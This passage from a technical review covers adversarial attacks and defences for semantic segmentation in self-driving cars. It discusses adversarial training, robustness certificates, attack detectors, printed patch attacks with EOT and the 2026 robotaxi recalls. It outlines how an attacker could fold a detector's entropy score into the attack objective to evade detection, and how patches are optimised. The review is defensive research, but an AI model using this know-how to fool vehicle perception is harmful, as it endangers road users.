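In their 2026 re-test, Matyasko and colleagues measured 39.0% at 8/255 with their single best attack. This is higher than the score Croce and colleagues had published, because a single attack is weaker than SEA's combination. Halmosi and colleagues scaled the images differently and measured 72.1% on clean images where the others measured 75.2%, so their lower figure may partly reflect the set-up. All three teams still agree that the model keeps over 40% of its clean score at 8/255, while DDCAT keeps none. By 12/255, most of the benefit is gone.

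Croce and colleagues also tried training with the loss functions that had made their attacks stronger, but saw no benefit. A loss that ignores misclassified pixels is useful for an attack, but training has to correct those pixels.

### Large objects survive and small ones vanish

Halmosi and colleagues also found that, on Pascal VOC, the smaller of the two PIR-AT models they tested scored 32.8% under attack on pooled mIoU but only 13.2% on image-wise mIoU. On clean images the two scores were almost equal, at 72.1% and 74.1%. The likely explanation is that the model protects large objects at the expense of small ones. The label maps fit this explanation, since the attack completely deleted several small birds in one image but left part of a large bird in another.

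If the same thing happens in street scenes, an adversarially trained model could have a fairly high mIoU under attack while missing distant pedestrians. Scoring each object separately, as Wang and colleagues propose, would test this more directly.

It is uncertain whether this happens there. In the Cityscapes tests, the fully adversarial models scored slightly higher on image-wise mIoU than on pooled mIoU (22.7% and 20.3% for SegPGD-AT), the reverse of the Pascal VOC pattern. But those models had already lost most of their mIoU on clean images, so an attack had less left to remove.

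### What is known about street scenes

Neither Croce and colleagues nor Matyasko and colleagues tested a PIR-AT model on Cityscapes, so the most successful method has no street-scene result. Its Pascal VOC scores may not carry over to street scenes. On ADE20K, which has many more classes than Pascal VOC, PIR-AT scored 31.7% on clean images, 17.2% at 4/255 and 4.9% at 8/255.

The most recent street-scene comparison comes from Song and colleagues, who trained DeepLabv3 on Cityscapes with several attacks and tested at 8/255:

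| Training | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 60.1% | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 46.7% | 30.6% | 21.9% |
| Erosion attack, 3 steps | 53.4% | 30.5% | 21.0% |
| Erosion attack, 7 steps | 50.9% | 33.1% | 25.4% |

Training with Song and colleagues' erosion attack works better than training with plain PGD on both clean and attacked images, which conflicts with Croce and colleagues' finding that the choice of loss made no difference to training. But a 20-step test with plain cross-entropy cannot settle the disagreement. Song and colleagues' training objective adds the loss on clean images to the loss on attacked ones, much like the batches of half clean and half attacked images that failed in the stronger test. Their models might therefore well score close to zero under ten combined attacks.

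Nearly all of these results are for convolutional networks, which build up their output from local filters. According to Yan and Yin, driving models have largely moved to transformers, which let every region of the image influence every other, and their robustness is still an open question. The one transformer in Croce and colleagues' work, trained on ADE20K, scored 14.9% at 4/255 and 5.3% at 8/255, about the same as their convolutional model.

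### Certificates from noisy copies

An attack gives only an upper bound on a model's worst-case score, whereas a certificate gives a lower bound. Formal verification is the most direct way to get a certificate. It calculates every output the network could produce within the budget, but it cannot yet handle large networks. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, note that the segmentation networks in even the leading verification competitions have fewer than a million parameters.

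Randomized smoothing avoids the problem by treating the network as a black box. Fischer and colleagues adapted it to segmentation in 2021 as SegCertify. The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the image, runs the network, and repeats this many times. Each pixel gets the label the network predicted most often across the noisy copies.

The guarantee rests on the fact that a small shift of the image barely changes the cloud of noisy copies around it. Suppose a pixel gets the label "road" in at least a share τ of all possible noisy copies, with τ above one half. Then no perturbation smaller than

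R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

can stop "road" from winning, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.2 and τ = 0.69, R is 0.1. The size of a perturbation here is its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of all squared changes, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.

The method cannot run all possible copies, so it estimates each pixel's share from a sample and certifies only the pixels that pass a statistical test. An image of 1024 × 1024 pixels needs about a million tests. If each had a 0.1% chance of error, about 1,000 pixels could receive false certificates. SegCertify therefore limits the chance of even one error in the whole image to a level the user sets, such as 0.1%. With fewer than a hundred copies, this requires an almost unanimous vote. Where the vote is not clear enough, the method abstains and gives the pixel no label. Massena and colleagues count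 these abstentions as errors, which seems right for driving, since a planner has to decide how to treat every part of the road ahead.

### Certificates from a limit on the network

Massena and colleagues build the guarantee into the network instead. They constrain every layer so that the network as a whole is L-Lipschitz: if the input changes by some distance, the output changes by at most L times that distance. For a correctly labelled pixel whose top score exceeds the second-highest by a margin M, no perturbation smaller than

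R = M / (√2 · L)

can change its label. With L = 1 and a margin of 0.014, R is about 0.01.

This also limits how many pixels an attacker can flip at once, because all the changes to the output share one budget, so the squares of the flipped pixels' R values cannot add up to more than ε². With ε = 0.1, an attacker could flip at most 100 pixels with R = 0.01, or 10,000 pixels with R = 0.001. To find the worst case, the method sorts the pixels from least to most robust and counts how many fit within the budget. This takes almost no time after the single network run.

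The two methods gave these results on Cityscapes images of 1024 × 1024 pixels, on an NVIDIA A100 data-centre processor:

| Method | Budget (L2) | Pixels certified correct | Runs of the network | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz network | 0.1 | 81.8% | 1 | about 0.1 s |
| SegCertify | 0.1 | 83.1% | 80 | 62 s |
| Lipschitz network | 0.17 | 77.3% | 1 | about 0.1 s |
| SegCertify | 0.17 | 84.8% | 120 | 63 s |

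SegCertify does better at the larger budget than at the smaller one only because Massena and colleagues used a larger number of noisy copies at the larger budget. Because SegCertify is so slow, they ran it on only 100 images, while they ran the Lipschitz network on the full test set. Schuchardt and colleagues later refined smoothing by using the fact that distant pixels influence each other little. Their method took 153,600 copies and 20 minutes per image.

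Smoothing is far too slow for a moving car, which at 50 km/h travels more than 800 metres in the 62 seconds needed to process one image. A developer could still run it before release, and 500 test images would take about nine hours. But the certificate covers only the majority vote over noisy copies of an image, so it does not apply if the car runs the plain network to save time.

The Lipschitz network comes much closer to real-time speed. Massena and colleagues describe it as compatible with real-time use, and its run time of a tenth of a second may be fast enough for some functions. That is still nearly four times as long as Tesla's 27.7-millisecond cycle, even on a data-centre processor. The method also rules out standard transformers, because their attention layers are not Lipschitz-continuous.

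### How much a budget of 0.1 covers

The certified budget of 0.1 limits the L2 norm of the whole perturbation, while a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, limits the change to each colour value, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. An image of this size has 3.1 million colour values. Changing all of them by one brightness level, or 1/255, gives an L2 norm of about 7, which is 70 times the certified budget. An attacker who stays within the certified budget can change only about 650 values by one level each, which is all three values in about 217 of the image's million pixels. None of the pixel-level attacks on street-scene models stays within that budget when it uses its own full budget on every pixel. The certificates are sound, but they cover perturbations far smaller than the ones developers test against.

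The certified score is also pixel accuracy, which can stay above 99% when a pedestrian disappears. Massena and colleagues can also certify other measures, including the share of a class's pixels that the network misses, which would be the relevant one for a pedestrian. They demonstrated it on polyps in images from inside the bowel. At a budget of 0.1, they could guarantee only that the network would miss no more than 61% of the polyp pixels, and at 0.3 no more than 87%. The true worst case may be considerably better, because the calculation allows for every output change of the permitted size, including many that an attacker could not produce in practice. Still, a guarantee appears much harder to get for a small class than for the whole image.

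While the car is driving, the correct labels are not available, so the method can certify only that the predicted labels are stable. A shadow that the network confidently labels as a pedestrian can receive a certificate as easily as a real pedestrian.

A printed patch needs a different kind of certificate because it changes a small area by a large amount. Changing one colour value by 26 levels already exceeds an L2 budget of 0.1. In 2022, Yatsura and colleagues proposed demasked smoothing, which hides part of the image, fills the gap with an inpainting model and segments the result, then repeats this with other parts hidden. A fully hidden patch cannot affect the output. If the masks are arranged so that any patch up to a given size is visible in only a minority of the copies, the other copies outvote it. The method does not require a special segmentation network, but each mask adds another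 round of inpainting and segmentation. Small objects are a likely weak point here too, since an inpainting model given only road around a gap will probably fill it with road.

### Detecting an attacked image

A detector leaves the segmentation model unchanged and tries to recognise attacked images. Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*, use the fact that attacks often leave the network less certain of its labels. They measure uncertainty at each pixel by entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

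H = −(1 / log K) · Σ p_k log p_k

where p_k is the probability the network gives to class k and K is the number of classes. With 19 classes, a pixel with 99% on road and 1% on pavement has an entropy of about 0.02, and a pixel split evenly between the two has 0.24. The simplest detector averages this over the image and raises an alarm above a threshold. A more elaborate one combines the average entropy with two other uncertainty measures and the average probability of each class. Maag and colleagues trained it on clean images and on images from one weak attack, then tested it on other attacks.

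Across five networks and a wide range of attacks on Cityscapes, the detectors correctly classified 89.36% of images as clean or attacked. This figure is optimistic because it uses whichever of 40 thresholds worked best on the test images. A developer has to choose the threshold in advance and can't choose one that causes too many false alarms. Maag and colleagues also report how many attacks the detectors catch when 5% of clean images trigger an alarm. At that rate, a system running at 36 cycles per second would raise nearly two false alarms every second.

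Attacks that relabelled all pedestrians or all cars as road were surprisingly easy to detect, given how few pixels they change. For DeepLabv3+, a randomly chosen attacked image looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one 80% to 100% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Detection worked less well on transformers, which were also harder to attack. It worked badly against untargeted I-FGSM, an iterative attack much like PGD. This attack often makes the network assign a single wrong class to large areas with low uncertainty, so the entropy looks normal even though the label map is badly wrong.

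Other detectors use the network's internal features. Kernel density, a common measure, estimates how close an image's features lie to those of ordinary images with the same predicted class. Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception*, propose a detector for robots based on features from ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Their evidence is thin because they tested only the single-step attack FGSM and don't report how often the detector tells an attacked image from a clean one. Most of their results show how much FGSM damages segmentation.

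### An attacker who knows about the detector

Maag and colleagues assume that the attacker has full access to the segmentation model but not to the detector, and they did not test an attack designed to evade it. This is a generous assumption, since their method is public and uses only the network's ordinary output. An attacker could build a similar detector and add its score to the attack's objective, for example by maximising

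L(θ, x + δ, y) − c · H̄(x + δ)

where H̄ is the average entropy over the image and c sets how much the attacker cares about staying hidden. Both terms have usable gradients, so the same search can pursue both. The I-FGSM results suggest that this would not be difficult, because that attack already produces confident errors although nobody designed it to.

Some detectors instead compare several outputs, such as the labels from different networks, or the label map and a depth estimate from the same image. This makes the attacker's task harder, but Halmosi and colleagues point out that one perturbation can cause errors in several tasks or models at once. They consider detection useful in practice but not a "hard" defence. Sharawy and colleagues also acknowledge that attacks adapted to detectors can bypass many of the existing ones.

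Detection is more convincing against attackers who do not know about it, and perhaps as a general warning that an image is unusual. But even a correct alarm does not restore the label map. The car has to brake, rely on its other sensors or hand control to the driver, and an attacker who can trigger alarms at will can force one of these responses without fooling the segmentation model.

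## Printed patches in road scenes, and whether the vehicle reacts

An attacker outside the car cannot edit the camera's image but can put up a poster in the camera's view. An adversarial patch is a printed or displayed pattern that causes errors when it appears in a camera image. The pattern can use any printable colour, so a limit on per-pixel change such as 8/255 does not apply, but the patch can alter only the pixels it covers. To do more harm than an ordinary advertisement of the same size, it has to change the labels of pixels outside the patch, which is possible because a segmentation network labels each pixel using its surroundings.

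Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, tested patches pasted into Cityscapes photographs, on billboards in the driving simulator CARLA, and on a poster outdoors. In a follow-up, *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022) added paired patches and attacks on chosen classes. Both studies concentrated on ICNet, BiSeNet and DDRNet, three networks fast enough to run in a car.

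### Patches that work from more than one viewpoint

A pattern that an attacker computes for one photograph usually fails when the camera moves or the light changes. Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with this by searching for the pattern that does the most damage on average over many conditions:

δ* = argmax over δ of E[ L(f(g(x, δ, t)), y) ]

Here x, y and L mean the same as in PGD. δ is now the patch, and t is a random change in its position, size, brightness or noise. The function g places the changed patch in the image, f is the network, and E averages over images and changes. Arnab and colleagues similarly averaged an attack over many random versions of JPEG compression.

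This reliability makes the patch weaker, because one pattern has to work in every condition. Nesti and colleagues pasted patches of 300 × 600 pixels, or 8.6% of the image, into Cityscapes photographs. DDRNet's mIoU was 9% with a patch tuned for one fixed position, 45% with an EOT patch, and 65% with a random pattern.

Part of the damage from the random pattern probably comes from the pixels it hides. The follow-up scores only the pixels outside the patch, which isolates its influence on the rest of the scene. These are the mIoU figures for EOT patches:

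| Network | No patch | Random, 300 × 600 | EOT, 150 × 300 | EOT, 200 × 400 | EOT, 300 × 600 | Two EOT patches, same total area as 300 × 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 78% | 75% | 62% | 55% | 43% | 21% |
| BiSeNet | 69% | 65% | 48% | 32% | 22% | 20% |
| DDRNet | 78% | 76% | 70% | 63% | 53% | 35% |

Rossolini and colleagues computed each patch on 250 training images and scored it on 500 others, so these patches work on scenes they were not made for. Splitting the area between two patches helped the attacker against ICNet and DDRNet. Against BiSeNet, it made little difference at the largest size and weakened the attack at the smaller ones. The slower PSPNet, which draws on a wider area of the image, did worse than all three. In Nesti and colleagues' test, the largest EOT patch reduced PSPNet's mIoU from 79% to 1%.

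The single patches were always near the centre of the image, where a real camera would more often capture the road or the vehicle ahead than a billboard. The paired patches, one in each half of the image, more closely resemble advertisements on both sides of a street.

Tests in which the attacker tries to erase a single class are more relevant to pedestrian safety. Rossolini and colleagues computed pairs of patches for individual images and averaged the results over 100 attacks. Pedestrian IoU fell from 65% to 26% on DDRNet, from 56% to 30% on BiSeNet and from 48% to 19% on ICNet. Attacks that relabelled the road as pavement were far more effective on two of the networks, reducing road IoU from 97% to zero on DDRNet and from 96% to 7% on BiSeNet, but only to 81% on ICNet.

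A moving car's camera captures a new image many times a second, so a patch that works on only one image is of little use. Rossolini and colleagues argue that an attack that doesn't fully succeed on single images will not work across a whole set. By that reasoning, this method appears unable to produce a fixed poster that reliably hides pedestrians. The argument does not rule out a poster that stops DDRNet from recognizing the road.

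### From a simulated billboard to a printed poster

Nesti and colleagues next added billboards at three places in one of CARLA's towns and adapted the networks to simulated images. Each billboard carried a 3.75 × 7.5 metre patch. Besides the EOT patch, they tried a scene-specific one, which uses the exact positions of the camera and the billboard instead of random placements. To use this patch, an attacker would need to choose a street corner in advance and model it. The table gives the mIoU with a random pattern on the billboard, then with the scene-specific patch.

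| Network | Scene 1 | Scene 2 | Scene 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 51% → 48% | 64% → 61% | 63% → 59% |
| BiSeNet | 44% → 31% | 60% → 58% | 47% → 45% |
| DDRNet | 51% → 46% | 62% → 49% | 65% → 59% |

The average loss is under 6 points. An EOT patch with the same number of pixels lowered these networks' scores by about 13 points when the team pasted it into Cityscapes photographs. The patch tuned for a fixed position had done the most damage in those photographs, but it now lowered scores by at most two points. Tests that paste such a patch into stored images are therefore weak evidence of what a billboard can do.

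For the outdoor test, the team took 1,000 photographs of their own city with a dashboard camera, computed an EOT patch for ICNet and printed it as a 1 × 2 metre poster. The poster changed the labels over a sizeable area around it, while a printed random pattern did not. Labels further from the poster stayed correct, and the effect weakened as the team moved the poster away from the camera. The main paper shows these results in pictures, without an mIoU or distances, so it does not quantify how much of the digital effect survived printing.

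The poster was also much smaller than the simulated billboard. It has to be within 11 metres of the camera to fill as much of the image as the billboard does at 40 metres. A car at 50 km/h covers those 11 metres in 0.8 seconds.

Nesti and colleagues conclude that the limited effect casts doubt on the practical relevance of these attacks. This seems fair for posters like theirs, but they printed a patch for only one network, the one they had judged most robust on Cityscapes. Rossolini and colleagues also found that the damage often stays close to the patch. This could still be dangerous, because the area around a roadside poster can include a person waiting to cross. Failing to segment that person would barely lower the mIoU for the whole scene.

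### Why some networks contain the damage and others spread it

How far a local disturbance spreads depends on the design of the network. In *Benchmarking the spatial robustness of DNNs via natural and adversarial localized corruptions*, Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues (2026) compared 14 versions of seven designs on Cityscapes. They corrupted part of each image and measured pixel accuracy separately inside and outside the corrupted part. In one test they divided the image into squares of 256 × 256 pixels and added heavy random noise to about half of them:

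| Network | Clean image | Inside the noisy squares | Outside them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B1 (transformer) | 80.9% | 42.2% | 77.7% |
| DeepLabV3 with ResNet (convolutional) | 80.6% | 16.3% | 58.1% |
| PSPNet (convolutional) | 81.6% | 15.6% | 59.8% |
| DDRNet23 (convolutional) | 83.2% | 13.7% | 59.8% |

The transformer kept almost all its accuracy outside the noise and was over twice as accurate as the others inside it. Its advantage was smaller with synthetic snow. Under the heaviest snow, all 14 models scored between 12% and 25% inside the affected squares, and the transformers were clearly better only outside them.

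Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues then put an adversarial perturbation in a square of 100 × 100 pixels at the centre of the image, and the ranking reversed. Outside the square, the accuracy of a transformer fell from 73% to 25% at a budget of 16/255, and to 17% at 32/255. DeepLabV3 with a ResNet backbone lost much less accuracy. PSPNet was an exception among the convolutional models and lost a lot of accuracy once the square measured 200 × 200 pixels. Moving the square to a corner hardly reduced the transformers' losses.

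They attribute both results to the transformers' attention layers, which can use clean regions to interpret noisy ones but also let an attacker's square affect predictions across the whole image.

The attack figures are a worst case across several attacks on each image. The team ran three attacks per image, each aimed at the pixels that the previous ones had failed to flip, and counted a pixel as wrong if any of the three had flipped it. With a 200 × 200 square at 16/255, one attack removed about 60% of the transformers' accuracy, and five attacks together removed about 95%. A car would never encounter all the errors behind the larger figure at once, because they come from different perturbations. The perturbations were also digital and specific to each image, so a printed square would probably reduce accuracy less.

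In this benchmark, the models that coped best with local noise were the easiest to attack locally. At least when comparing designs, this is evidence against treating a large robustness gap as a sign of failures in ordinary bad conditions. A developer who chose between these models on the attack results alone would pick one that handles local noise worse.

Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues tried to get both kinds of robustness by combining a transformer and a convolutional model in an ensemble, which takes a weighted average of their class probabilities:

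g = γ · f₁ + (1 − γ) · f₂

With γ at 0.4, the ensemble kept most of the convolutional model's resistance to attack and made fewer errors under noise, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. It is unclear which network had the larger weight, because the team's formula makes γ the convolutional model's share, but their description of the trend fits the opposite reading. The team attacked the ensemble itself, which is the right test. However, random noise was the only natural corruption they used in this comparison. The car would also have to run two networks on every frame.

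### Tracking over time

A wrong label map is dangerous only if the car acts on it. In a modular system, other software first combines the output from many frames, compares it with data from other sensors and plans a path, and each of these steps can correct an error or pass it on.

A tracker keeps a list of the objects around the car, predicts where each will be in the next frame and matches new detections to those predictions. If a detection is missing, the tracker keeps the object on the list for a short time, typically up to three seconds. If misses were independent, an attack that makes the camera miss a sign in 90% of frames would have only a 2% chance of hiding it for 36 frames in a row, about a second of driving. The real chance is higher because a patch that works from one spot usually also works from half a metre further on.

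Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured the effect of tracking on attacks that hide stop signs from object detectors, which draw boxes around objects instead of labelling pixels. The team printed five attacked signs, filmed them at distances of 4 to 45 metres, and recorded how often four detectors found them in each distance band. They then ran a simulated car at 25, 30 and 35 mph, randomly dropping detections to match the recorded rates. The car had a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo system and conventional controllers. It never ran a stop sign in any setting, although the attacks succeeded in about 45% of cases when the team evaluated the detectors alone.

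The car kept stopping because the tracker always picked up the sign before the car needed to brake, which at 30 mph was about 15 metres from the sign. Under one attack, the YOLOv3 detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. Most of the attack's successes came further out, where missing the sign did no harm.

The detector scores are also misleading because they count signs the detector would have missed without an attack. The most successful attack, on YOLOv2, had a success rate of 71.2%, which is the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign, averaged across the nine distance bands. Without any attack, that average was already 66.4%, because the detector never found a sign more than 20 metres away. The attack therefore added only about five percentage points.

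Wang, Luo and colleagues dropped detections independently in their simulation, which favours the car because a real patch could cause longer runs of misses, and long runs defeat a tracker. When they redesigned the attacks around the sign's realistic size in the image and the distance at which the car has to brake, the rate of stop-sign violations rose by around 70%. This presumably means 70 percentage points, since the earlier attacks had caused no violations.

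### Signs that production cars remember

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published attacks on four production cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They had no access to the cars' software, so they built the patches using two public detectors and relied on them transferring to the cars. Of the 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign type, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, both against stop-sign recognition in the same car, succeeded in all three. The overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models.

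The team suggests that one reason is a form of memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. This memory lasts until the car has passed the sign's position, far longer than ordinary tracking.

With such a memory, a single detection is enough for the car to register a sign, so hiding a sign is much harder than faking one. Suppose the car has five separate chances to detect a sign and the attack works on each with probability 0.5. To hide a real sign, the attack must work all five times, with a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%. To fake a sign, it needs to work only once, with a probability of 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. When Wang, Xie and colleagues rescored older hiding attacks with memory taken into account, the success rates of some fell from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or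 less, even with full access to the model.

But memory cannot fully explain why the attacks failed. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the car fooled by two attacks did have memory. Differences between the public detectors and the cars' own networks probably explain much of the rest.

The cars also had plenty of time to see the signs. The team drove towards them at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, in bright sun in an empty rooftop car park. That approach takes 22 seconds, compared with under 4 seconds at 30 mph, so an attack might succeed more often on a real street. But an attack counted as successful if the dashboard simply failed to display the sign. The test did not measure whether the car would then have driven through a junction, and in cars like these the driver is still responsible for stopping.

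Both studies concern signs, which do not move, so a car can still use a stop sign's stored position after a minute. A pedestrian's stored position is out of date within a second or two. Temporal memory should therefore protect less well against a label map that repeatedly misses a pedestrian, although neither experiment tests this.

### Other sensors and the planner

A second sensor can correct the camera if the attack does not affect both. Lidar measures distances by timing laser pulses, so it can still detect an upright object when a printed patch makes the camera system label a nearby pedestrian as road. Whether the car stops depends on how it combines the two sensors. If it brakes when either one detects an obstacle, it will stop for the pedestrian but also brake for every false detection. Requiring both sensors to detect an obstacle avoids most false detections, but the car can then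 hit the pedestrian. Lidar helps less when a patch makes the camera system label road as pavement, because the two surfaces differ by little more than the height of a kerb. A stored map may be a better check in that case.

The planner can also ignore an error well away from the car's path, or leave enough room for it. But a neural-network planner can magnify small errors in its input. Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, ran three learned planners on an Audi Q8 test car at three junctions in Ingolstadt, Germany. Each planner received 97 numbers describing the car's motion, the lane and up to ten nearby road users, and predicted the car's path over the next 20 time steps. On clean input the errors stayed below 0.08 metres. When the team perturbed the numbers with ten steps of PGD, the predicted end of the path often moved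 by more than 5 metres, and in the worst case by almost 8.

These results do not show that a wrong label map would send a car 8 metres off course. Mohan and colleagues assumed an attacker who could bypass the cameras and alter the planner's input directly. Their budget of 0.05 applied to every number in its own unit, so some changes were much larger than others. It allowed an object's position to shift by only 5 centimetres, but in the usual unit of one over metres, the same change in lane curvature is enough to turn a straight road into a bend with a radius of 20 metres. A planner that follows such a bend is responding correctly to its input. The car also never acted on the predictions, so the experiment leaves out the corrections a moving car makes as new data arrive.

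No experiment here traces an error from a printed patch through a segmentation network to the brakes. The stop-sign simulation comes closest. In it, attacks that ignored the rest of the system achieved nothing, while attacks designed around it usually worked. Scoring only the label map can therefore overstate the danger from the first kind of attack and understate the danger from the second.

### Attacks on lidar labels

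In lidar semantic segmentation, a network assigns a class to every point in a cloud of distance measurements. Printed patterns and limits on colour changes have little relevance here. An attacker would have to move, add or remove points, for example by firing laser pulses at the sensor or by placing an object with a misleading shape near the road. Wang, Xie and colleagues cite earlier work on spoofing and jamming lidar, and Nesti and colleagues cite physical attacks on lidar object detection. Success against a detector does not carry over directly to segmentation, because a detector fails if it loses one box, while an attack on segmentation has to change the labels of enough of an object's points to make the planner treat it as something else.

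### Tests and real attacks

Researchers carried out all the attacks described here as tests. The two that worked against a production car took place in an empty car park, and the team reported them to the manufacturer. These tests show what an attacker could do under given conditions, but not whether or how often anyone has maliciously attacked the perception of a car in use. An attack with a sticker might also be hard to recognise afterwards unless an investigator finds the sticker, since a car that misses a sign behaves the same way whether the cause is a sticker or low sun.

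An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign could also cover it with a bag or take it down, which is easier and works on every make of car and on human drivers too. A patch may go unnoticed for longer, because a person sees a slightly odd sign and still stops. For now, though, a patch has a low chance of fooling any particular car whose software the attacker does not know.

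## The robotaxi recalls of 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, driverless taxis in the United States drove into floodwater, past closure signs and into smoke, although nobody had attacked them. Their operators reported the failures to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and recalled every vehicle that ran the affected software.

### Certification by the manufacturer, correction by recall

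US manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards. NHTSA does not approve a model before sale, but it can investigate vehicles in use and order a recall if it finds a safety defect. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, and none specifies how well a car must perceive the road. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, a press release from July 2026, the agency has started to develop performance standards for automated vehicles. Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* reports that NHTSA hopes to finish them before the current presidential term ends. Until then, federal regulators will mostly start examining a perception system after it is driving in public.

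Waymo and Amazon's Zoox own all the vehicles they recalled, so they can carry out a recall by updating the software remotely or limiting where the cars drive, without bringing any car into a workshop. In each filing, the company estimates that 100% of the recalled vehicles have the defect, because they all run the same software. The number of vehicles recalled therefore reflects the size of the fleet, not the number of failures.

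NHTSA then supervises the repair. In its reply to the flood recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the agency required Waymo to describe the missing final remedy in an amended report. It also reminded the company that it must by law file eight quarterly progress reports and then three annual ones.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers flooded roads, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers freeway construction zones, and Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers heavy smoke.

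| Recall | Vehicles | Events described | Decision to recall | Final remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, flooded roads | 3,791 | 1 (20 April) | 24 April | Still in development in the May filing |
| Waymo, construction zones | 3,871 | 13 (11 April to 18 May) | 8 June | Software on all driverless cars by 29 June |
| Zoox, heavy smoke | 105 | 1 (20 June) | 7 July | Software released on 15 July |

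### Water that the car had detected

The flood recall followed a single event in which an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. The Washington Times (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away, with no one injured. According to Waymo, the defect is that on faster roads the car may slow but not stop after it detects a lane that may be too flooded to cross.

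The system therefore at least partly recognised the hazard but responded wrongly. It may also have misjudged the depth, which would be a different kind of perception error. A label map would not help much with that, because a puddle and a flooded creek can both be correctly labelled "water". The planner has to get the depth from another source or stop whenever the depth is unknown.

On the day of the event, Waymo used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to stop its cars from driving at times and in places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. These restrictions make a car less likely to encounter a flood, but they do not improve how it responds to one.

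### Closed lanes on the freeway

The construction-zone filing describes two groups of events. In Phoenix, on 11 and 19 April, six cars drove past signs that closed a freeway ramp and entered construction zones. Waymo states that the cars did not recognise the signs. The road authority had planned these closures, so accurate closure data could have kept the cars away even without recognising the signs.

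On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed an adjacent lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo said the system wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. A car may therefore have recognised the zone but entered it to avoid another hazard. The filing does not include the number of cars that made each error.

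The remedy is new software that addresses both possibilities by improving recognition of construction zones and ranking them above other freeway hazards. It also slows the car when the system detects that the car may already be in a construction zone, which limits the harm regardless of why it entered. Waymo had suspended freeway driving after the Bay Area events and began resuming it on 25 June.

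### Smoke over a fire scene

On 20 June, an empty Zoox robotaxi encountered heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene, which the fire crew had not yet marked with cones. The car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote worker, and the crew placed cones across two of the three lanes. Zoox found no injuries and no similar event in its records.

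Zoox describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", which could mean that the car missed the smoke or that it detected the smoke and kept driving. NHTSA's reply, *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), describes a failure to detect. But the update improves an "existing capability", so the earlier software could detect some smoke. The hard braking also shows the car eventually reacted to something.

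Smoke differs from a missed cone or sign because it removes information from the image. If smoke completely hides a firefighter, no network can label that person, however robust, so the car has to treat the loss of visibility itself as a reason to slow down or stop. Before the new software was ready, Zoox strengthened its existing measures for keeping cars away from active fires.

### What the filings leave out

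All three filings leave the recall form's field for the cause of the defect blank, and none names a camera network, a lidar network, a tracker or a planner. A car can miss a ramp closure because a sign detector fails, because the system combines its sensor data badly, or because an end-to-end model never learned what the sign means. The filings therefore don't provide enough evidence to count any of these recalls as a segmentation failure.

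The right fix still depends on whether the car failed to recognize a hazard or recognized it and responded badly. Better training images might have helped in Phoenix but would probably have done little in San Antonio, where the car had already detected the water.

### The regulator's letter

On 8 July, the day Zoox first filed its recall, NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison wrote to all developers of driverless systems about a "clear pattern" of automated vehicles interfering with emergency services (NHTSA, 2026). Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones.

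Morrison called the inability to detect and respond to such situations a "functional insufficiency", a term in safety standards for a system that works as built but is not capable enough. His wording covers both detection and response, so a company can't answer the complaint just by showing that its cameras worked. He also rejected calling emergency scenes "edge cases", the industry's usual term for rare situations at the limits of what a system can handle. If a burning building is an ordinary part of city driving, a developer should prepare for it before removing the driver.

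In the letter, NHTSA asked developers to present their solutions at meetings before the end of the month and warned that it would use its enforcement powers against those that left significant problems unsolved. The letter is not a finding against any company and sets no minimum performance standard. It also omits the number of incidents and the number of emergency scenes that the cars passed safely, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate from it.

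Zoox's safety committee decided on the recall the day before the letter, after about two weeks of talks with NHTSA, so the letter probably did not prompt it. Despite the smoke defect, NHTSA (2026) granted Zoox a two-year regulatory exemption starting 31 July, 16 days after the software fix.

### Checking a remedy on school buses

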